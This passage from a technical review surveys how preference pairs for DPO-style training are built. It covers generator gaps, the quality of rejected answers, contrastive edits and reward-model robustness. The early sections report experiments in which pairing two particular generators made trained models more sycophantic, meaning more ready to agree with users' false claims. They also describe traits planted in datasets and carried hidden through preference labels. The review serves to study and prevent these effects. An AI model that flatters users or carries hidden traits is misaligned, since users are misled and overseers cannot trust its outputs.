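| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% | 6.6% |

The Llama row is evidence that the effect depends on the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates rather than on the chosen model's absolute rate. Llama-3.1-8B gives in more than three times as often as Qwen3-32B, but it had a weaker effect as the chosen generator because the model that generated the rejected answers was also fairly sycophantic.

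Larger models tend to be more sycophantic in this test, so the label might be passing on some other trait that comes with size. The OLMo 2 models help separate sycophancy from size because the smaller model is the more sycophantic one. Preferring the smaller model's answers raised the rate of sycophancy and preferring the larger model's did not, as the ratio predicts. In the last row, however, the effect followed size. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring its answers nearly doubled the starting rate, and preferring those of Qwen3-4B halved it. The ratio is a good predictor overall, but it can't be the only factor.

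Both the chosen answers and their comparison with the rejected answers matter. SFT on the chosen answers from the full dataset raised the rate to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other preference-training methods raised it at least as much as DPO. Two of the six are variants of Anchored Preference Optimization, which Hugging Face used to train SmolLM3 on answers from the same two Qwen models. Blank and colleagues did not test SmolLM3.

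### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues looked for a few bad examples that could have caused the sycophancy and that developers could delete, but found none. Only 4% of the conversations in the dataset had more than one turn, and a user corrected the model on a fact in only 11. In those 11, both answers did what the user asked, and the chosen one was simply better.

They also considered Shapira and colleagues' explanation that labels favouring agreement teach a model that agreeing is good. An AI judge found that 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. To someone reading them, the pairs would therefore seem to teach the model not to agree with mistakes.

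Next they tried an automatic filter. It measures how DPO changed the model's internal activity on the test questions, then finds training pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differ in a similar direction. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with this filter had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

The amount of data mattered more than the choice of pairs. Training on 10,000 random pairs from the Qwen generators gave a sycophancy rate of 14%. The rate rose to 27% with 50,000 pairs and 31% with 75,000, about the same as with the full DPO stage. A developer could therefore delete over 70% of the full dataset and still get about the same rate.

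*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general mechanism in which most examples correlate very slightly with any given behaviour, even when their content is unrelated to it, and many slight correlations in the same direction can add up to the behaviour. With a fixed pair of generators, the labels probably supply that common direction. The paper's method for selecting such examples has taught a model to reply in Spanish from a dataset without any Spanish. But when Blank and colleagues used the method, the 25,000 pairs it ranked as most sycophantic made a model at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did. Such a small difference would be expected if the signal is spread thinly over nearly every pair.

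Auditing the whole dataset may be more promising than inspecting individual examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for a written instruction capturing a dataset's hidden trait. The method recovered traits that researchers had planted by choosing which preference pairs to include. It is not known whether it would also detect sycophancy that comes from an ordinary pair of generators.

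### One model or many

Both papers found fixed pairings of two different generators to be the worst option. Wang and colleagues recommend that a single model write both answers, while Curci and colleagues recommend many models. An extension of the formula for guessing labels shows why either of these seemingly contradictory remedies can help.

Let p_strong and p_weak be the rates at which two generators use some feature. Suppose a judge who doesn't care about the feature now picks the strong model's answer in a share q of the pairs. The chosen answers then have the feature at a rate of q × p_strong + (1 − q) × p_weak, and the rejected answers at a rate of (1 − q) × p_strong + q × p_weak. Subtracting one from the other and putting the result into the formula gives

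> accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |2q − 1| × |p_strong − p_weak|

The common recipe always labels the strong model's answer as chosen. If bullet points appear in 90% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's, a classifier that looks only at bullet points can guess the label correctly 80% of the time. If a judge picks the chosen answer instead, and prefers the strong model's answer in only 70% of pairs, the accuracy falls to 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 62%, where 0.4 is 70% minus 30% and 0.6 is 90% minus 30%.

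Three approaches weaken the link between which model wrote an answer and whether it is labeled chosen or rejected. Using one model for both answers makes p_strong and p_weak equal, so the last factor is zero. Using many models with a judge brings q closer to one half, because most models sometimes win and sometimes lose. Using many models without a judge leaves q at 1 in each pairing, but the gap varies from pairing to pairing, and some of the variation cancels out.

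Style can still matter with any of them. A judge who likes bullet points will create a style gap between chosen and rejected answers even when both come from one model. If better models tend to write longer answers, length will still correlate with the label in data from a pool of models, as Curci and colleagues acknowledge. The labels can also carry a trait by themselves. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), training on preference labels made a model favour a particular animal more, and swapping the labels made it favour the animal less, although the effects were weak in the small model used.

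Each remedy also has a drawback. Two answers from the same model are likely to miss the same things, and a pair can't correct a fault that both answers have. A pool offers more variety but takes more work, and it seems to need a judge to be fully effective.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of refusals for training a small model to refuse unsafe requests. People wrote one set, and the model wrote the other when a system prompt told it to refuse. The human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other skills, so the developers used the model's own. The author is then the same, but the instructions still differ, and a model told to refuse may write differently in other ways too.

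### Where the explanation falls short

Training sometimes works well when one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, so a difference in authorship doesn't always do harm. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* and *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) both report gains from such pairs. Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths solutions. A weak 3-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected solution, and models with between 4 and 49 billion parameters wrote the chosen ones. The stronger the model that wrote the chosen solutions, the more the trained model improved on science and coding problems, though its maths scores hardly changed.

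A wider gap between the generators may strengthen the useful signal as well as the shortcut of recognising the author. Scores on reasoning problems may mostly reflect the useful signal, which could explain why the wider gap did not lower them. Lee and colleagues did not measure safety or sycophancy, so their models could have improved at coding while becoming more sycophantic. Similarly, the fixed-pair model of Blank and colleagues became slightly more accurate on the knowledge test, rising from 56.3% to 57.7%, while its sycophancy tripled.

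Nobody has identified the features that carry unsafe behaviour or sycophancy from the generators to the trained model. Curci and colleagues showed that style can reveal the label but did not remove the stylistic differences from their training data, which they considered impractical for such a varied dataset. Like Wang and colleagues and Blank and colleagues, they trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in much larger models is unknown.

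A useful experiment would keep the same two generators and the same answers, but have a judge decide which answer in each pair is labeled chosen. The labels would then depend on judged quality rather than on which model wrote the answer. Wang and colleagues describe a version of this, in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answer and the trained model's own, but their full table of safety results does not include it.

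## How much the quality of the rejected answer matters

A developer who pairs a strong model with a weak one has to decide how weak the second should be. In 2025, two research groups gave seemingly conflicting advice on this. Pan and colleagues concluded that the result depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and much less on that of the rejected ones. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, even mediocre chosen answers can improve a model, provided the rejected ones are worse. Both groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through SFT but not preference training, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement.

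### Changing one answer at a time

Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and had a reward model rank them. They ran DPO on datasets that held either the chosen or the rejected answer fixed and varied the other. The last column shows the average score on their four other benchmarks, which cover maths, general knowledge, instruction-following and truthfulness.

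| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | Average of four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |

The quality of the chosen answer affected AlpacaEval scores far more than the quality of the rejected answer. Improving the chosen answer from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the quality of the rejected answer moved the score by at most 2.9.

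The effects were more even on the other four benchmarks, where the quality of the chosen answer made a difference of about 3 points and that of the rejected answer about 2. Training a model to prefer the second-best answer to the worst even worked better than training it to prefer the best to the second-best. This pattern did not repeat on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, where the chosen answer changed scores on the same benchmarks by 2.4 points and the rejected answer by only 0.5.

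In the bottom row, training the model to prefer the second-worst answer to the worst doubled the AlpacaEval score. That gain was more than half as large as the gain from the best answers. This result is close to what the delta learning hypothesis predicts.

Pan and colleagues explain the weak effect of rejected answers with their formula for DPO's target model, in which the ratio of an answer's chosen to rejected probabilities determines whether it gains probability. Suppose 1% of the chosen answers are wrong, 30% of the reference model's answers are wrong, and β is 1. The target model is then wrong 0.4% of the time if half of the rejected answers are wrong, and 0.05% of the time if 90% are. Both rates are close to zero, so making the rejected answers worse gains little. But this argument only covers faults that the chosen answers rarely have. For a trait that is common in both chosen and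 rejected answers, such as flattery, the rejected answers determine whether it becomes more or less common.

### Separating quality from the gap

When the rejected answer stays the same, a better chosen answer also widens the gap between the two, so the experiment above mixes the effect of the chosen answer's quality with the effect of the gap. To separate them, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback, controlling the average reward-model score of the chosen answers and the average gap. Scores closer to zero are better.

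| Average score of chosen answers | Average gap | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The cleanest comparisons are between the first two rows and between the fourth and fifth, because each pair has identical chosen answers. Widening the gap added 1.4 points in one pair and 0.8 in the other. With the gap roughly constant, better chosen answers added 8.7 points (first and third rows) and 7.1 points (fifth and sixth).

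The quality of the chosen answers still matters more than the gap between chosen and rejected answers after adjusting for the size of each change. One extra point of chosen quality added 2.3 to 4 points on AlpacaEval, while widening the gap by one point added 0.3 to 0.9. The smallest gap was 1.34, so the test provides little evidence about pairs whose answers are nearly equal in quality.

A further experiment suggests that the rejected answer can matter in a way that its quality score doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues mixed in rejected answers written by the model itself, which made up 10% of the data. With high-quality chosen answers, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a bigger change than any they got by varying the quality of the rejected answers. With low-quality chosen answers, it rose only from 25.8 to 27.7.

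### Gains from two weak models

Tülu 3's developers built its original preference data by collecting answers from strong models and having GPT-4o rate them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but did not use a judge. They took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from the next smaller model in the same family.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average on eleven benchmarks | Tülu on AlpacaEval |
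|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The best of these cheap datasets matched the original, even though GPT-4o rated the chosen answers in it lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. The recipe also worked on a second model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its score from 50.0 to 55.0. The model's own, much more expensive data raised it to 54.8.

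The 3B Qwen model is called weak because of its average score, which was about the same as that of Tülu, the model it helped to train. But it scored twice as high as Tülu on competition maths (63.1% against 31.2%), so Tülu's gain on that benchmark may be partly ordinary imitation of a better model. Only about 15% of the total gain came from the four benchmarks on which the Qwen model was weaker than Tülu, and more than a third came from AlpacaEval alone.

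Imitation can't explain everything, though. On a test of instruction-following, training raised Tülu's score from 71.3 to 78.6, even though the Qwen model scored only 64.0.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B on what was left. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers paired with the rejected ones raised it slightly, to 64.5.

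### Why the difference can point the right way

A geometric interpretation of Geng and colleagues' proof for a simple classifier helps explain this. A classifier of this kind is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and it labels an example 1 if the example lies within 90 degrees of the arrow. The correct rule is also an arrow, and the classifier's error rate is the angle between the two arrows divided by 180 degrees.

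Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and its two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. The student's arrow is then 36 degrees from the correct direction, and the teachers' arrows are 54 and 72 degrees from it. Imitating either teacher would make the student worse, but preference training moves the student, on average, along the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's. If all arrows have length 1, the better teacher's arrow extends cos 54° = 0.59 in the correct direction and the worse teacher's extends cos 72° = 0.31. The difference is 0.28, so preference training can improve the student even though both teachers are worse than the student.

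The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, which are usually almost perpendicular to the student's errors in a space with many dimensions. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student.

In this proof, the useful part of the signal depends on the difference between the teachers, not on how good the better one is. That supports the hypothesis, but the proof uses a simpler loss than DPO, one that has no reference model and whose push on the model never weakens. The proof also implies that a wider gap always helps more, which is not what happened with language models.

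### How wide the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model from 1 to 5, and they defined a pair's delta as the difference between the two models' average scores. Tülu's performance after DPO rose with the delta until the delta reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend.

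The 1.5B model's answers were an exception. As chosen answers, they helped less than their delta predicted, perhaps because the model is much weaker than Tülu. Once the chosen answers came from a model about as good as Tülu, making them better helped little.

Training a model to prefer the 72B model's answers harmed it when the rejected answers came from the 32B and 14B models, but helped when they came from smaller models. Because the chosen answers were the same throughout, the difference came from the rejected answers. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the quality of rejected answers matters little.

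Pan and colleagues saw no such harm when they preferred the best answer to the second-best, which may be because of how they labelled the answers. Their reward model had ranked the answers to every prompt, so the preferred answer should usually be better even when the gap is small. Geng and colleagues preferred the larger model's answer, but when two models are almost equally good, the smaller one often writes the better answer. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the size-based labels for the 3B and 1.5B models, and it would presumably agree with fewer for the 72B and 32B models. Geng and colleagues suspect instead that training suppressed good behaviour. Having a judge relabel the two harmful datasets would help to show which explanation is right.

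### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3*, which Geng co-wrote, applied delta learning to a full family of open models in late 2025. One of them, Olmo 3 Think, writes out its reasoning before answering. Its developers trained it with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and report gains at each stage. They credit the preference pairs with extending the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could provide and preparing it for reinforcement learning.

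For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, the Olmo 3 team added multi-turn conversations and adjusted answer lengths to encourage concise replies. Evidently, a quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers was not enough to produce the style they wanted.

The recipe pairs Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B, which gives it good chosen answers and a very wide quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. This is sensible because it follows the advice of both research groups, but it also means the recipe's success can't show which group is right.

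### Correct and incorrect reasoning

The obvious way to make a preference pair for a maths problem is to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. Lee and colleagues tested how much correctness matters. They had a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model write solutions to 3,500 problems, then made four sets of pairs, one for each combination of correct or incorrect chosen and rejected solutions. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on each set.

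All four sets raised the model's maths score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The score rose most when the chosen answer was correct and the rejected one incorrect, and least when both were incorrect. The pattern was slightly different for science and engineering questions.

| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Score on science and engineering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26% |
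| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63% |

The two sets with an incorrect rejected solution did best, regardless of the chosen solution. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may transfer better than learning to imitate correct solutions. The differences are about half a percentage point, so this is weak evidence at best.

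They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. However, the bottom row makes other explanations harder to dismiss. If correct solutions usually have better reasoning, then training the model to prefer incorrect ones should have worsened its reasoning and lowered its maths score, but the score rose. A single model's solutions may differ little in reasoning quality, or DPO on any such solutions may have some general benefit. Training on the same solutions with random labels would distinguish these possibilities.

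To find out which qualities of the reasoning matter, Lee and colleagues had an AI judge rate each solution from 1 to 5 in five respects:

- whether it uses the values and constraints given in the problem
- whether the overall plan makes sense
- whether each step follows from the one before
- whether the calculations are right
- how much of the text is relevant

One study used 16,500 pairs in which a 32B model had written the chosen solution and a 3B model the rejected one. For each aspect of quality, it selected the pairs with the largest gap between the two solutions. A model trained on the top 5,000 pairs scored within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set on hard maths problems. Selecting by how well the steps follow from each other gave the best or nearly the best results most consistently.

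This result is useful for saving computation but is weaker evidence about what the model learns. A solution whose steps don't follow from one another probably has other faults too, so the five selections overlap. The comparison is also with the full set rather than with 5,000 random pairs, which might have done almost as well.

### Wrong programs from smaller models

Unit tests allow a stricter experiment on programs, because every chosen answer can be correct and every rejected one incorrect. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes as students. They first trained each student with SFT on working programs by GPT-4o. They then ran DPO on a separate set of 24,248 prompts, with a working GPT-4o program as the chosen answer and a failing program as the rejected one. Only the source of the failing program varied. The table gives the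 share of sampled programs that passed the tests on 5,000 new problems.

| Source of the failing programs | 7B student | 14B student | 32B student | 72B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first SFT stage only) | 55.6% | 60.2% | 62.9% | 65.2% |
| None (more SFT on the chosen programs) | 56.3% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
| A 0.5B model | 58.5% | 62.5% | 65.1% | 67.3% |
| A 3B model | 57.7% | 62.6% | 65.5% | 67.3% |
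| The student before SFT | 54.6% | 59.6% | 63.9% | 65.9% |
| The student after SFT | 52.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% | 65.1% |

Rejected programs from every smaller model the researchers tried worked better than the student's own. For the 7B and 14B students, training against their own mistakes was worse than skipping DPO. This is surprising, since a student's own mistakes seem to be what it needs to unlearn.

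The result depends on the measure, though. With four attempts per problem, the 14B student trained against its own mistakes solved 73.7% of the problems at least once, compared with 74.0% for the one trained against the 3B model's mistakes. The first student could solve almost as many problems, but did so less reliably. When the 72B student always picked its most likely next token, the advantage of training against smaller models' mistakes nearly disappeared.

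Cai and colleagues then took the rejected programs apart, with these results for the 14B student:

| Rejected text | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| Gibberish of the same length | 60.9% |
| Programs written for other prompts, with their tokens shuffled | 61.7% |
| Programs written for other prompts | 62.0% |
| Programs written for the same prompt | 62.6% |

Using gibberish as the rejected answer added nothing to SFT on the chosen programs. Real rejected programs did better than gibberish, and about 60% of that benefit remained when they answered a different question, even though such programs can't show what was wrong with an attempt at the original one. The student may be learning something general, such as avoiding the habits of small models. If so, the link between a program's label and the model that wrote it, which did harm in other experiments, was useful here because the small models'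 habits went together with bad code.

Another test showed that rejected answers of equal quality can have different effects. For each prompt, Cai and colleagues sampled eight failing programs from the same model and picked one that was either likely or unlikely under the 14B student. The likely and unlikely picks passed the same share of unit tests and had similar lengths. For all five source models, rejecting the unlikely programs gave results 0.5 to 1.3 points better than rejecting the likely ones.

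### What a near miss can teach

Cai and colleagues illustrate the choice between crude and subtle mistakes with a function that should return the largest number in a list. The correct program returns `max(xs)`. One wrong program returns `min(xs)`, the smallest number. Another returns `max(0, max(xs))`, which works unless all the numbers are negative. For the list −3, −1, the three programs return −1, −3 and 0.

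Each program can be described by two features. The first is 1 if the program looks for the largest number and −1 if it looks for the smallest. The second is 1 if the program fails to go below zero when it should, and 0 otherwise.

| Program | Features | Correct program minus this one |
|---|---|---|
| `max(xs)` | (1, 0) | |
| `min(xs)` | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| `max(0, max(xs))` | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |

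Rejecting `min(xs)` strongly teaches the student to look for the largest number but doesn't teach it to drop the zero. Rejecting the near miss teaches it to drop the zero, but since both answers in that pair look for the largest number, that feature cancels out. Which pair is more useful depends on what the student still gets wrong. A student that already looks for the largest number would learn more from the near miss.

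The example therefore gives no reason to expect smaller models to make better negatives. Cai and colleagues argue that near misses tend to offer too little useful contrast in practice. Likelihood displacement doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the chosen programs lost more probability when the rejected answers were the 3B model's mistakes than when they were the student's own.

### The case for smaller gaps

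In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) argue the opposite, that a model learns too little from terrible rejected answers. DPO gives little weight to pairs the model already separates well, so a pair with a terrible answer should soon stop contributing to training.

Their remedy is to improve the prompts. One prompt asks, without any context, how long the needle inside the monkey's ear is, and the model invents a length. They had GPT-4o rewrite such prompts and then generated new pairs. The rewritten version of this prompt asks about the needles vets typically use for monkeys' ears. With Llama 3 8B and DPO, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 11.9 to 18.8.

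When Pan and colleagues compared clear and unclear prompts, the best of 16 answers scored 0.150 for the clear ones and 0.128 for the unclear ones, while the worst scored 0.092 and 0.063. The gap was only slightly smaller for clear prompts, and both answers were better, so this doesn't show that smaller gaps help. Pan and colleagues would attribute the improvement to the chosen answers being better.

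The argument about weights also depends on β. With this experiment's β of 0.01, a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 only when the two log ratios differ by 100. Long answers can reach such differences, but a pair does not become useless just because one answer is obviously worse.

### How far the findings fit together

Much of the conflict between Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues comes from what they measured. AlpacaEval is the main measure for Pan and colleagues but only one of eleven for Geng and colleagues. It compares the overall impression that answers make, which a model can apparently learn by imitating good ones. On UltraFeedback, SFT on the best answers alone achieved 97% of the AlpacaEval improvement that DPO achieved with the best and worst answers, but only half of the improvement on the four other benchmarks. In the weak-pair experiments, the AlpacaEval score also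 depended on which model wrote the chosen answers, ranging from 15.8 to 36.1.

Saturation probably explains much of the rest. If widening the gap stops helping at some point, an experiment whose gaps are all past that point will show little effect from the gap. Likewise, the quality of the chosen answers will seem unimportant if they are all at least as good as the model's own. The two groups scored quality with different judges on different scales, so we can't tell whether one group's gap of 1.34 is larger or smaller than the other's gap of 0.55.

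The starting model matters in the code experiments. The students had already learned from GPT-4o's programs, and more SFT on such programs changed their scores by between −0.2 and 1.6 points. They had little left to learn from the chosen answers, so most of the improvement had to come from the rejected ones.

The evidence suggests that a rejected answer has to be reliably worse than the chosen one, but that making it even worse adds little benefit. Once it is reliably worse, its source can matter more than its score. Results differ on which source is best, since a small share of the model's own answers helped in general chat while its own failed programs did harm. The studies mostly measured ability, but a wide gap between two generators can raise sycophancy along with benchmark scores, so the best rejected answer for one purpose may be a bad choice for another.

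One experiment could settle most of the dispute. Using Tülu-3-8B-SFT and one set of prompts, researchers would sort many answers to each prompt into five levels of quality, with the middle level matching the model's own answers. They would train on pairs of answers from every combination of a higher and a lower level, and run SFT on each level alone. A single judge would label each pair and score all the answers on one scale. If Pan and colleagues are right, the results should depend almost entirely on the level of the chosen answers. If Geng and colleagues are right, the results should depend on the distance between the two levels until that distance is large enough, even when both levels are below the model's own.

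Within each combination, the researchers could also compare rejected answers that the model is likely to produce with equally bad ones that it is unlikely to produce. This would show whether the result from code holds for ordinary conversation. They would need several runs of each combination, because many of the differences reported so far are about one point. They should also measure safety and sycophancy as well as ability.

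## Building pairs that differ only in the intended respect

Picking two generators leaves most of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers to chance. A developer can instead decide how the answers should differ and construct them to differ in that way. Every method for doing this leaves some unwanted differences, which vary by method.

### Editing the model's own answer

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called CLAIR. The model being trained writes an answer, and a stronger model edits it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The edited version becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one.

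In one example, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The original answer gives the number in Paris as two at one point, which the edit corrects to three. But the edit also adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", so even a light edit changed more than the mistake.

To test the method, the researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on each. Chosen and rejected answers shared 43% of their distinct tokens under CLAIR, where GPT-4 Turbo edited the model's answer. They shared 39% when the model wrote both answers and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one, and 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch. By this measure, the edits were only slightly closer to the originals than a second attempt by the same model.

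### A loss that specifies the direction

An edit by a stronger model is usually better than what the model would write itself, so training should make it more likely, which DPO does not guarantee. *Anchored preference optimization* (APO) is a family of losses that specify whether the chosen answer should gain or lose probability. With s(y) for an answer's DPO score, as before, the two main versions are

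> APO-zero loss = −sigmoid( s(chosen) ) + sigmoid( s(rejected) )
>
> APO-down loss = sigmoid( s(chosen) ) − sigmoid( s(chosen) − s(rejected) )

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one more. It is meant for pairs whose chosen answer is better than the rejected one but worse than what the model already writes. The table compares the losses at β = 1.

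| Change in probability | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen doubles, rejected halves | 0.22 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| Chosen halves, rejected falls to an eighth | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.47 |

DPO scores the last two rows equally, while APO-zero scores the second-to-last row higher and APO-down scores the last row higher. APO-zero still scores the last row above no change, so it discourages likelihood displacement but doesn't rule it out.

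### How the edited pairs compared

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured accuracy on two sets of hard questions with known answers, released in June and August 2024. They saved the model after each of 18 passes through the data and reported the highest-scoring version, which inflates every method's score. The table shows gains in percentage points. "Best" means the best of five training methods, including SFT on the chosen answers.

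| Pairs | DPO, June | Best, June | Best, August | Best, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's edit over the original (CLAIR) | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.95 | 5.08 |
| The model's own answers, judged | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.35 | 7.63 |
| Other models' answers, judged | 1.10 | 2.70 | 4.80 | 2.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the model's | −5.00 | 2.45 | 5.05 | 6.99 |

The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows. In both, GPT-4 Turbo produced the chosen answers and the model in training wrote the rejected ones, but DPO helped slightly when the chosen answers were edits and did serious harm when they were written independently. For the independent answers, the best method on all three measures was SFT, which ignores the rejected answers.

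The case for CLAIR over judged pairs is weaker. Its large lead in June depended on APO-zero, since DPO worked much better with the model's own judged answers. The lead shrank to 0.6 points in August and reversed on AlpacaEval. Llama 3 8B is also far behind current models, and an editor that greatly improves its answers may improve a stronger model's answers less.

### The editor's style

In CLAIR, the stronger model has edited every chosen answer and no rejected one, so any sign of editing predicts the label. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed how much this can matter. They tested whether a reward model's score for a film review depends on whether the review starts with a vowel, which it shouldn't. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite these to start with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed the typos,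 and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone comparing the two versions could wrongly attribute that rise to the change of opening letter.

Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o changed the review back to start with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so comparing them correctly shows that the vowel makes no difference. The proof that this works on average assumes that the editor's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to that of the intended change. The first assumption fails if the editor lengthens an answer to make it more helpful and shortens it to make it less helpful.

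Reber and colleagues designed this to measure reward models, but the same idea applies to building training data. The editor could rewrite both answers, or improve some answers and damage others. If improved answers are chosen as often as damaged ones are rejected, whether an answer was edited no longer predicts its label.

### Two prompts that differ in one word

An older method controls the prompt rather than the answer. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a model answer the same conversation twice, with a note in parentheses asking for a harmless response the first time and a harmful one the second. The answer to the "harmless" prompt was automatically labeled as the chosen one. The researchers then trained a reward model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning.

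They recommend making the two prompts as similar as possible, even if a more elaborate pair would produce a stronger contrast, because every extra difference in wording can create an unintended difference in the answers.

The experiments used the first generation of LLaMA models, so the results are dated, but they still show when the method is useful. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model trained with RLCD.

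| Compared with | Model that wrote the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, labelled by that model | 7B | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| Ordinary pairs, labelled by that model | 30B | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| The RLCD pairs, relabelled by that model | 7B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| The RLCD pairs, relabelled by that model | 30B | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

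The 7B model could write a good and a bad answer on request but could not reliably tell which was which. At 30B, the model's own judgement was about as good as the label from the prompt, and better for outlines. Human raters nevertheless rated RLCD at least as highly as ordinary pairs on every task. Current models are far better judges, so there is now little reason to trust the prompt without checking the answers.

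A model may not do what the prompt asks. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the answer to the positive prompt isn't guaranteed to be the better one, and checks using a score from the model itself.

Changing one word in a prompt can also change more than one thing in the answer. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested this with simulated users. When researchers changed one attribute of a user, such as appetite for risk, all 13 models also changed unrelated everyday choices, such as how vivid a colour they picked. Telling the models that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter did not prevent this. RLCD depends on the same kind of selective control, although the study did not involve preference data.

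### Answers borrowed from other prompts

A third approach leaves the original pairs alone and adds new ones, so that features unrelated to the prompt stop predicting the label. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, took each prompt with its chosen and rejected answers and added four answers from two other, randomly picked prompts. This yields 14 new pairs:

- In eight pairs, one answer belongs to the prompt and the other does not. The one that belongs always wins, even if it was originally the rejected answer.
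- In six pairs, neither answer belongs to the prompt, and the label is a tie.

Suppose 80% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones have bullet points. Guessing the label from bullet points alone is then right for 70% of the original pairs. In the eight new pairs with a winner, half of the winners and half of the losers were originally chosen answers, so 60% of both have bullet points and the guess is no better than chance. Across all nine pairs with a winner, accuracy drops to (0.7 + 8 × 0.5) / 9 = 52%. The calculation would be the same for emoji or a favourite opening phrase, even if nobody knew the feature existed.

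Most of the new pairs were too easy, so the researchers kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's predictions were clearly off. This increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The table compares reward models based on Gemma 2 9B. The first four rows show how often the reward models picked the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test. The last two describe language models trained with DPO on pairs that each reward model had labelled.

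| Measure | Ordinary data | With borrowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
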